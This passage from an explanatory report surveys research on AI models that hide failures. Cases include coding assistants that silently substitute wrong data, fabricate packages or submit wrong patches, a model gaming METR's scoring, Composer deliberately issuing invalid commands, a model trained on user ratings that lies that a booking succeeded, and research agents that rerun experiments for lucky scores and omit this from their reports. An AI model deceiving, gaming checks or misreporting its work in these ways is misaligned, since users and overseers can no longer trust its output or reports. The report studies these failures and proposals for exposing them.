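Twiss ran ten trials with each model. GPT-4 mostly exposed the problem by explaining that the column was probably missing or by adding code to report it. GPT-4.1 usually printed the names of the existing columns so that the user could look for the right one. In all ten trials, GPT-5 used the row's position in the table instead of the missing column, which is the silent version above. Twiss found a similar but less consistent trend among Anthropic's Claude models.

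Anyone who looks at the new column will see that it just counts 1, 2, 3. But programs usually pass such a column straight to the next calculation. If a lender used it to calculate a credit score, the score would depend partly on the order of the applicants in the file, and no one could tell this from the score alone.

GPT-5 gave this kind of answer in all ten trials, which is fairly strong evidence about this one prompt. If it did so less than 74% of the time, ten in a row would occur in fewer than one series in twenty. The result is weak evidence about coding in general, because Twiss tried only one task and the choice of column name matters. "index_value" resembles "index", the standard name for the row numbers, so a person might also guess that the user had mistyped it, which makes GPT-5's mistake arguably humanlike. A missing column called "income" would not have led to the same guess.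 Twiss also classified the answers himself, after his own work had convinced him that the assistants were getting worse, and OpenAI has since released several successors to GPT-5.

### Silent failures in larger studies

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) is the study closest in design to Twiss's. The researchers gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy, such as using a package that does not exist or counting the distinct items in a stream exactly with a fixed amount of memory. The models wrote code anyway in 54% of cases and refused in 31%. A language model judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 130 of 138. Two-thirds of the fabrications came with no caveat, and 43% were code that compiles and runs but does not do what its comments or explanation claim.

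Many of the others would fail as soon as somebody tried to install the invented package, unless an attacker had registered the name first. Sixteen of the 17 models gave instructions for "dotenv-vault-lite", a package that does not exist. One model described another invented package as a Microsoft library, and Dasu and colleagues point out that this removes the reader's reason to check.

The models were good at noticing requests that looked odd, catching 86% of misspelt package names, but they fabricated code 94% of the time when a fictional name was correctly spelled. They could have been much more cautious, since they wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests.

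Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, studied ordinary bugs that do have a solution. He ran four models five times on each of 50 bugs from real Python projects and used the projects' tests to judge the patches. Subtracting the share of runs that fixed the bug from the share that submitted a patch gives the share that submitted a wrong one:

| Model | Fixed the bug | Submitted a wrong patch | Submitted nothing | Bugs with five wrong patches out of five |
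|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65% | 32% | 3% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 20% | 30% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 56% | 0% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 81% | 1% | 33 |

Checking only whether a patch was submitted would catch 60% of Gemini's failures and none of GPT-5's. Gemini fixed fewer bugs than Claude but submitted fewer wrong patches, because it more often submitted nothing. Mehta calls this honest abstention. That seems generous, because every time Gemini submitted no patch, it had been repeating the same commands in a loop, and most of those times it had nearly reached its 250-step limit. Such a failure is easy to notice, like a crash, but it hardly shows that Gemini recognized it couldn't fix the bug.

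Repeating the task would not have exposed most of GPT-5's errors. When all five patches for a bug were wrong, they tended to resemble one another, as if the model had misread the problem the same way each time.

In another of Mehta's tests, he fixed the bug in advance and gave the models the old bug report, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5 left the code alone in 40% of runs, more often than any other model. GPT-5 never exposed Twiss's missing column, so its better result here is a good reason not to judge a model's caution from one task.

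Silent failures are also common in data analysis, the kind of work Twiss's program came from. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examined 580 zero-scoring runs by an AI agent that repeatedly checks its own work. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. In one task, asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, it paired every entry in one list with every entry in the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. A reader expecting five rows would notice that error, but in another task the agent lost a year of data when it joined two tables, which is much harder to spot.

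Newer models still struggle with such tasks. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks using the simulated records of a food delivery company. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 34.8%. Models often analysed the wrong quantity or pursued the wrong objective, and neither mistake makes a program crash.

The usual checks on code miss many silent failures. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 170 of them in 1,030 attempts by AI agents to repair code in security-focused datasets, and found that tests and review by a language model were not enough to detect them. Salesforce's VIBEPASS benchmark uses programs that look nearly correct but contain a hidden fault. None of the 12 leading models tested could reliably find and repair the faults.

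An agent that misses its own mistake may then build on it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests when given them separately completed only about half of the chains. A small error rate can have this effect. If an agent has an independent 3% chance of making an unnoticed mistake on each request, it has only a 54% chance of getting through 20 requests without one. The study found that agents' code, once verified, was nearly as good a base for further work as human code, but that agents asked to review code could barely tell whether it was correct.

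These studies show that silent failures are common, but none of them compares successive versions of the same model, so Twiss's claim that they have become more common remains largely untested. The closest comparison is between models of different sizes. Dasu and colleagues found that models with at least 80 billion parameters wrote code for theoretically impossible requests 32% of the time, compared with 84% for those with 7 billion or fewer. The gap was smaller for requests involving packages and features that did not exist, at 61% compared with 88%. Coding errors also still cause crashes. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 compilation and runtime errors in code written by seven models.

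### Why a model might hide an error

Twiss offers an explanation that he calls a guess. Companies that make coding assistants can see whether users accept the suggested code, and they may train their models to produce code that gets accepted. As more inexperienced people use the assistants, more users will accept any code that runs. A model trained on their choices could learn to prevent crashes by any means.

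The wording of the request could account for some of the result. Twiss asked for code without commentary, and GPT-4 sometimes broke this rule to explain the problem. A newer model that follows instructions more closely would leave out that explanation. But GPT-4.1 revealed the missing column while obeying the instruction, so the wording does not force a model to hide the problem. Phrasing still has a large effect. In Dasu and colleagues' experiment, models fabricated code 21 percentage points more often when the request was phrased as routine work than when it was phrased as a question. Repeating Twiss's test with and without his instruction would be an easy way to measure how much it contributed to the result.

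Automatic tests are a stronger rival explanation. Developers train coding models largely by running the models' programs and rewarding those that pass. If a crash, a refusal and a wrong answer all score 0 and a right answer scores 1, a model that guesses what the user meant never scores worse than one that crashes or refuses. If the test checks only that the program runs, replacing a missing column with row numbers earns the full reward. Wen and colleagues' programming model, trained on two easy tests per problem, likewise learned to write wrong programs that passed the tests people tried.

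Recent models exploit automatic scoring. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol can complete, measured by the time a person would need. METR had flagged some of the model's attempts. Counting them as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Those attempts presumably satisfied the scoring program in ways that METR did not accept.

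The two kinds of training should produce somewhat different errors. Training on tests rewards only code that passes, whether or not it looks right to a person, while training on users' reactions rewards anything that stops them from objecting, including a reassuring explanation. GPT-5's answer to Twiss is consistent with both.

### Training on what users accept

Some developers train coding assistants on whether users accept their suggestions. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a version of an open-source code editor in which a suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses the Tab key within ten seconds, and as rejected otherwise. That gives the user time to see whether a line looks right, but seldom enough to run it.

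The company behind the code editor Cursor uses a more elaborate method for its model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved model every five hours. In one comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. An error that nobody notices improves both figures as much as a correct edit does.

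The post shows that Twiss's mechanism is realistic, but the misbehaviour it reports differs from what he describes, because Composer avoided tasks instead of inventing answers. At first, the company discarded training examples that contained invalid commands, so the model learned to issue one on purpose when it was likely to fail a task and would otherwise be penalised. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write.

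Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the work, because people who need working code may reject code that would pass a benchmark. This is convincing for crashes and obviously wrong code, but less so for silent failures. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, whereas a lender might not discover a meaningless column until months after its customers have defaulted. The company noticed that Composer was asking too many questions because the number of edits dropped sharply, and a silent error would not show up in such a statistic. The post also says that models like Composer are trained primarily in simulated coding environments, which gives some support to the explanation based on automatic tests.

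Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give better evidence that users' reactions can teach a model to hide failures, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one scenario, the user asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking software returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded instead of reporting the error.

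Williams and colleagues then had another model remove problematic conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about the booking but began to talk users out of making one, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers might never recognise this new error, whereas they would have discovered the lie at the airport.

The experiment used simulated users and fairly small models. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the results show what models can learn from such feedback but not how often they learn it.

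### Users and paid annotators

Paid annotators also approve wrong answers, as the RLHF experiments showed, but they usually rate answers to somebody else's question. The model has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Users, by contrast, reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams and colleagues found that even when only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everybody else.

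For coding, this would mean that beginners could have an effect even as a minority of users. A model that could recognize beginners from their requests might learn to suppress errors only for them, and average scores would hardly change. No study has yet looked for this in a coding assistant.

Users have some advantages as judges. They know what their program is for and can run it on their own data, and some of their feedback, such as whether they keep an edit, reflects what happened after they used the code. There are also many of them, and the developer doesn't have to pay them. But they have no duty to check carefully, and many rate an answer before its consequences appear. A developer can give annotators reference answers and more time, but has much less control over how users judge.

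The problem reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later because it flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

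Before the release, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and released the model. People can evidently approve of individual answers from a model whose general behaviour they would object to. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the ratings, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. The episode also did not involve code. The flattery became conspicuous once the model was widely used, whereas a wrong number in a spreadsheet is less likely to be noticed.

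### Research reports that leave out the failure

An AI system that writes up its own work can also hide a failure by leaving it out. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, try to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's improvement after an adjustment for training time, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

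The models' reports made their results look better than they were. When the models made little progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and got some flattering scores by luck. The effect can be large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of an unchanged method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models acknowledged in their working notes that the reruns would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the reruns in its report only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol left them out of its report.

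The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye say the reports were not directly untrue. A reviewer who checked them sentence by sentence might therefore find nothing to correct, much as half of the translation students overlooked the missing word "European". GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that already knew the published method, got the highest score by partly rebuilding it and did not mention this either.

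The experiment does not show that users' approval taught the models to write this way. Training on automatic scores could have the same effect, since it rewards a lucky run as much as a real improvement. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the models cheated deliberately or were confused. Either way, the researchers had to check each result themselves, which reduced the benefit of having an AI do the research.

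## Proposals for keeping failures conspicuous

A reviewer would have less to check if AI systems pointed out their own possible errors. Some proposals would train a model to decline a question, report its own failure or mark passages where its confidence is low. Others would leave the model unchanged and teach the reviewer where it tends to fail, or add a checker that catches different errors than she does.

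### Making "I don't know" pay better than a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Each was plausible because an invented date looks just like a real one.

Kalai and colleagues explain why such errors outlast others. A language model first learns to predict text, and it soon gets spelling and grammar right because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text. It can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so it can only know the ones it has read. Under certain assumptions, Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage a model will invent answers for at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20%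 of them wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Learning from text therefore removes many conspicuous mistakes, such as misspellings, and leaves plausible ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a shorter account of the research, adds that a model can avoid these errors by declining to answer.

Developers could teach a model to admit doubt in later training, but most benchmarks discourage it. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than an answer with some invented content. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits doubt. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but a benchmark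 that counted only right answers would have ranked it higher.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. The tester chooses how confident the model should be before it answers, t, and sets the penalty p at t/(1 − t), which comes from solving the guessing threshold t = p/(1 + p) for p. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. They want to add this rule to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can ignore a separate test for invented facts.

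Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried the idea on four models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to detect doubt. The model answers twice, judges whether the two answers agree, and declines if they do not. Their scores with and without a penalty make it possible to work out how many answers were wrong. These are the results per 100 questions when the questions did not mention any penalty:

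| Model | Right, without the check | Wrong, without the check | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

Every model lost some right answers with the check, so a developer who cares only about accuracy would not use it. A reviewer probably would want it, because it leaves fewer errors to catch. With Gemini 3 Pro, more errors would get past her only if the share she missed more than tripled, which is impossible if she was already missing a third.

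Stating the penalty in the question helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, it raised the models' scores by 3 to 20 points per 100 questions. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with a penalty of 9 means that more than one answer in ten was wrong, although the model should have answered only when its confidence was above 90%. The main objection to the proposal is that a model can weigh a guess correctly only if it accurately estimates its chance of being right, and these models overestimated theirs.

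Graders also have to recognise abstentions. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and a version that left out what the question was about. One incomplete question asked which tribe "this chief" belonged to without naming Geronimo. Under the study's rules, asking for the missing name counted as an abstention, but the two researchers who rated the replies marked many such requests as wrong answers. A later audit moved 247 replies into the right category. If raters made the same mistake during training, the model would learn not to ask for missing information.

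Models have improved a great deal on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise a model for declining to answer. When the test appeared in late 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67, although the company has since removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 12% incorrectly.

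Fable 5.2 leads the leaderboard, but one version of Gemini 4 has fewer hidden failures. Of the 21 questions in 100 that Fable 5.2 does not get right, it answers about 12 wrongly, or 57%. For the Gemini 4 version, this share is only 4%. It declines or only partly answers nearly all the questions it fails, which a reviewer can see at once. It must also get fewer questions right than Fable 5.2, because its net score of no more than 64 means that at most about 65% of its answers are correct. Suppose it gets 60% of questions right and 1.6% wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores 58 and loses to Fable 5.2. With a penalty of 3, it scores 55 and Fable 5.2 scores 43. Which model is better therefore depends on how much harm an error does, so a single leaderboard cannot rank them for every user.

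### Training a model to report its own failure

A model can decline to answer, or it can attempt an answer and then say that the attempt failed. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described training models to make confessions, reports on their own work that are rewarded separately. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, accept that rewarding such reports directly can work if trainers can define and score the behaviour reliably.

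A model's reports of its own failures are hard to score reliably when its errors are plausible. Suppose a grader judges whether an answer is right and rewards any report that agrees. If the grader notices a share d of the model's errors, a model that knows it has failed will earn the reward with probability d by admitting it and with probability 1 − d by claiming success. Honesty earns more reward only if the grader catches more than half of the errors. In the reading task of the RLHF experiment, the evaluators caught only about a third of the trained model's errors. Trainers can avoid this problem by rewarding reports only on tasks with known answers, but the habit of honest reporting may not carry over to other tasks.

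Feng and colleagues examined what happens to honest reporting when nobody rewards it. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. They started from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to say when its attempt had failed. Then they trained it further with a reward for correct solutions only, and repeated this training many times with small variations:

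| What differed between the training runs | Runs | Puzzles solved | Failures the model admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the puzzles and random choices while answering | 20 | 34% to 49% | 26% to 90% |
| Only how the computer grouped its calculations | 6 | 33% to 46% | 19% to 85% |
| Only random choices in the second half of training (the widest of eight tests) | 10 | Varied much less | 11% to 88% |

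The second row is especially striking because the grouping makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But computers round their results, and the tiny rounding differences grew during training into completely different reporting habits.

Whether a model flags its failures matters as much to a reviewer as its accuracy. If two models each solve 40 of 100 puzzles, but one flags 90% of its failures and the other flags 26%, the first leaves six failures for the reviewer to find and the second leaves 44. A developer who compared only their accuracy scores would think them equally good.

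Training for correct answers did not teach the model to hide its failures. On average, it admitted 68% of them before training and 63% after, and the rate rose in half of the 20 runs. Under this reward, whether the rate rose or fell was a matter of chance. Feng and colleagues saw the same with "Thanks for the question," a phrase unrelated to failure. When no rule determined its use, its frequency after training ranged from 0% to 90%. But when the model had already learned to use it only after a certain marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly after training.

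Recognizing the failure may not have been the model's main obstacle to reporting it, either. The model had learned to begin its report in a new paragraph, and inserting the paragraph break made it admit failure more often and more consistently. Adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make its reporting any more consistent than the break alone. But a model can check its answer to this puzzle unusually easily, by working out the sum and comparing it with the target, and it has no such test for whether it has misread a contract.

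Feng and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers in the proper format. The penalty cut the spread in reporting between runs by about half on the arithmetic puzzle and by more on a second task, but it also reduced accuracy, by about eight percentage points on the second task. It worked better on a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The share of failures that this model presented as successes fell from 27% to 14%, and the share it did not mention fell from 21% to 2%. It therefore acknowledged about 84% of its failures instead of 52%, and it also solved somewhat more puzzles. Most of the failures it still did not acknowledge were presented as successes, which is worse for a reviewer than leaving them unmentioned.

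These are small models on artificial tasks, and limited tests with two other model families, Gemma and Phi, did not show the same wide spread. Commercial models may be doing better. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for how often models summarised their coding work dishonestly, which were 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for the newer Fable 5. These figures come from Anthropic's own tests rather than everyday use, but a drop this large suggests that developers can reduce the problem substantially. Feng and colleagues' results are a reason to measure it again after every round of training, even if accuracy has not changed.

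### Marking doubtful passages

A long answer is rarely wrong throughout, so a model could mark the doubtful parts to show reviewers where to focus. Models already do this informally when they write "I think" or "might", and Sadi and colleagues measured how well such hedges match the models' errors.

The five models' hedging matched their errors poorly. They hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so three-quarters of the errors came without a warning. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. When a question left out its subject, the models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and otherwise mostly guessed, and 52% of the answers they gave were wrong. They hedged these wrong answers only slightly more often than their wrong answers to complete questions, and the difference could be due to chance.

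The trouble may lie partly in what models write rather than in what they know. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which its model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure about. A developer can therefore look for signs of doubt elsewhere, for instance in whether the model gives the same answer twice. Kalai and colleagues used disagreement as a reason to decline, but it could equally serve as a mark. Their results give a rough idea of how well it would work:

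| Kind of mark | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, five open-weight models | 25% | 11% |
| Two answers disagree, Gemini 3 Pro | 68% | 14% |
| Two answers disagree, GPT-5 | 68% | 14% |
| Two answers disagree, Grok 4 | 68% | 27% |
| Two answers disagree, Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 8% |

The hedges come from different models and questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a mark that covers two-thirds of the errors is much more useful than one that covers a quarter, because it points to more of them and limits the damage if the reviewer comes to rely on it.

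Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors without marks and 90% of those in marked passages. If the marks cover a quarter of the errors and she reads everything else as carefully as before, she catches 60% overall. But she may assume that unmarked passages are safe. If she then catches only 30% of the unmarked errors, her overall rate falls to 45%, which is worse than having no marks. The marks help only if she still catches more than about 37% of the unmarked errors. If they covered 68% of all errors, she would catch 61% overall even if she missed every unmarked one.

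In that last case, however, every confident error gets through. This is the main objection to marking, and a serious one. Doctors with automation bias sometimes fail to act because the system did not prompt them, and Sadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which users relied on whatever confidence a model expressed. A trial of marking should therefore report catch rates for marked and unmarked errors separately, because the average could rise even as confident, unmarked errors became almost impossible to catch.

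A mark based on disagreement also misses the errors that a model makes every time. Some of these will be misconceptions that people share, so the errors that go unmarked may also be the hardest for a reviewer to catch.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Even if a model cannot identify which of its answers are wrong, its developer may know which topics it is bad at and can tell users. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people the typical failures of two systems. People using an image-recognition system became more accurate, but people answering exam questions with GPT-3.5 did not. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) examined why the teaching had not helped the GPT-3.5 group.

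A pattern is worth teaching only if it covers a good share of the model's errors and the model fails often enough where it applies. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum failure rate at one wrong answer for every two right ones, then looked for such patterns in 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each one requires. Five skills qualified for GPT-3.5 and together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one qualified for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2%.

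This suggests the method will become less useful as models improve. Suppose a reviewer normally catches half of a model's errors, but 90% of those that fit a pattern she has learned. Teaching her GPT-3.5's five patterns would raise her overall catch rate to about 65%, while teaching her GPT-4o's single pattern would raise it to only about 54%. A better model makes fewer errors, but those that remain may be too scattered to teach as patterns. Its patterns may also change with the next version, and she would then have to learn new ones.

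Stringham and colleagues also suspected that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing. Someone who knows that a model is bad at statistics may still accept its answer because she is even worse at it. So they asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 exam questions. The participants then learned about the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large. People without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

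The results varied widely by subject. Participants' accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on general facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics. But it fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, where people seem to have applied a description that fit poorly. The study had no group that saw the questions twice without the lesson, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The descriptions could also have been better. They came from the 2023 study, whose method of finding patterns did worse in Stringham and colleagues' tests than showing a language model the errors and asking what they had in common.

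The strongest argument for intelligible mistakes is that a reviewer who understands why a model went wrong can work out where to look for similar errors. If she discovers that an assistant confuses two similar column names, she can check every place where similar names occur. Without understanding the error, she would know only that the assistant is sometimes wrong. No other proposal makes such direct use of people's ability to understand a mistake.

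An error pattern can be easy to teach even when it is unlike any mistake people make. For example, users can easily learn that a model miscounts objects in photographs, though people rarely miscount a few mugs. Penalizing unintelligible mistakes would not by itself make errors cluster, so a developer who wants teachable errors should also test whether people can predict the failures, as Stringham and colleagues did.

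### Adding checkers with other blind spots

A reviewer can also get help from checkers that overlook different errors from the ones she overlooks. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how much AI systems add to one another by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first set was too easy, and the models found nearly all of them. For the final set, he altered some statements and deleted others, such as the sentence that explains how the researchers calculated their main measure. Another language model then judged whether the systems' comments matched the planted errors. These are some of the results:

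| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial review service | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial review service | 30 | 125 |

All the systems together caught 93. Litvak also ran each general-purpose model three times, and the repeats found no further errors. The gain came from using different systems, as the theory of redundant software would suggest. Refine.ink found the most errors that no other system caught, but it caught fewer in total than several of the others and cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

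The blind spots still overlapped a great deal. All eleven systems and settings in Litvak's main results missed the same seven errors. Multiplying their miss rates shows that if each had missed errors independently of the others, there would almost certainly have been no error that all eleven missed.

All seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration (a plan that researchers file before they collect data) and about whether the paper reported every measure. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked. None of the systems flagged the missing statements. In AbsenceBench, a separate benchmark that Litvak cites, models were bad at identifying what was missing from a document even when they were given both the original and the shortened version.

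People are not good at noticing omissions either. Half of the translation students overlooked a missing word. AI checkers and human reviewers may therefore share this weakness, and if they do, adding more checkers of the same kind will not help much. A checklist might help, as counting instruments does in surgery. For example, an editor could require every paper to include a statement on preregistration and reject any paper without one.

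The main objection concerns false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper to catch seven planted errors. Some of the other comments must have been right, since the original papers surely had flaws of their own, but he reports that models also raise illogical or invented objections. The eleven systems together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper. At two minutes each, an editor would need about 12 hours to review the comments on one paper. The other ten systems caught 22 errors that GPT-5.5 missed, but they made 142 comments for each of those, compared with seven for each error that GPT-5.5 caught. Many of the comments were probably duplicates, and a few well-chosen systems would give most of the benefit, so the actual workload could be much smaller. But even with 50 comments to read, an editor may start to skim and then dismiss a correct one.

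It is also uncertain how far the results apply to ordinary errors, because Litvak spread the planted errors over many categories without knowing how common each is in real papers. He mentions a similar study across eight subject areas in which the best system found 71.6% of the planted errors, so the figure for psychology is probably not a fluke. Neither figure measures how many errors the system finds that a reviewer would miss, though that matters most to the reviewer. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same papers to people.

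### What each proposal needs

The proposals depend on true labels, a model that can detect and flag its possible errors, and the reviewer's attention, all of which are scarce.

| Proposal | True labels | Honest self-knowledge in the model | Reviewer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring that rewards abstention | Needed to score answers | Needed | Little, since she can see that the model declined |
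| Reports of failure | Needed to reward honest reports | Needed | Some, to read the reports |
| Marks on doubtful passages | Needed to test the marks | Needed, unless the marks come from comparing answers | A good deal, especially for unmarked passages |
| Teaching failure patterns | Needed to find the patterns | Not needed | A good deal, to learn and apply them |
| Additional checkers | Needed only to measure their errors | Not needed | A great deal, to sort true alarms from false |

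True labels are the easiest of these to supply, at least in mathematics and much of programming, where checkability training also depends on them. Trainers have few true labels for open-ended work such as legal advice or research, and every proposal that changes the model is less certain there.

Self-knowledge is a more awkward requirement because abstention, reports and marks all depend on it, so they tend to fail on the same errors. A model with high confidence in a wrong answer will not decline, will report success and will leave the passage unmarked. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and cannot detect 30 of them, and each of the three methods exposes 80% of the other 70, or 56 errors. If the methods failed independently, using all three would leave only about nine errors hidden. But none of them can expose the 30, so about 31 stay hidden, and a developer who had tested each method separately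 would badly overestimate the protection.

A checker that caught half of all errors, regardless of what the model believed, would reduce those 31 to about 15. A second method that relies on the model's own doubts would remove less than one. So once a model declines or reports most of the failures it knows about, the reviewer's time is better spent on outside checks, such as a different system, a source she can look up, or a colleague who has not seen the model's answer.
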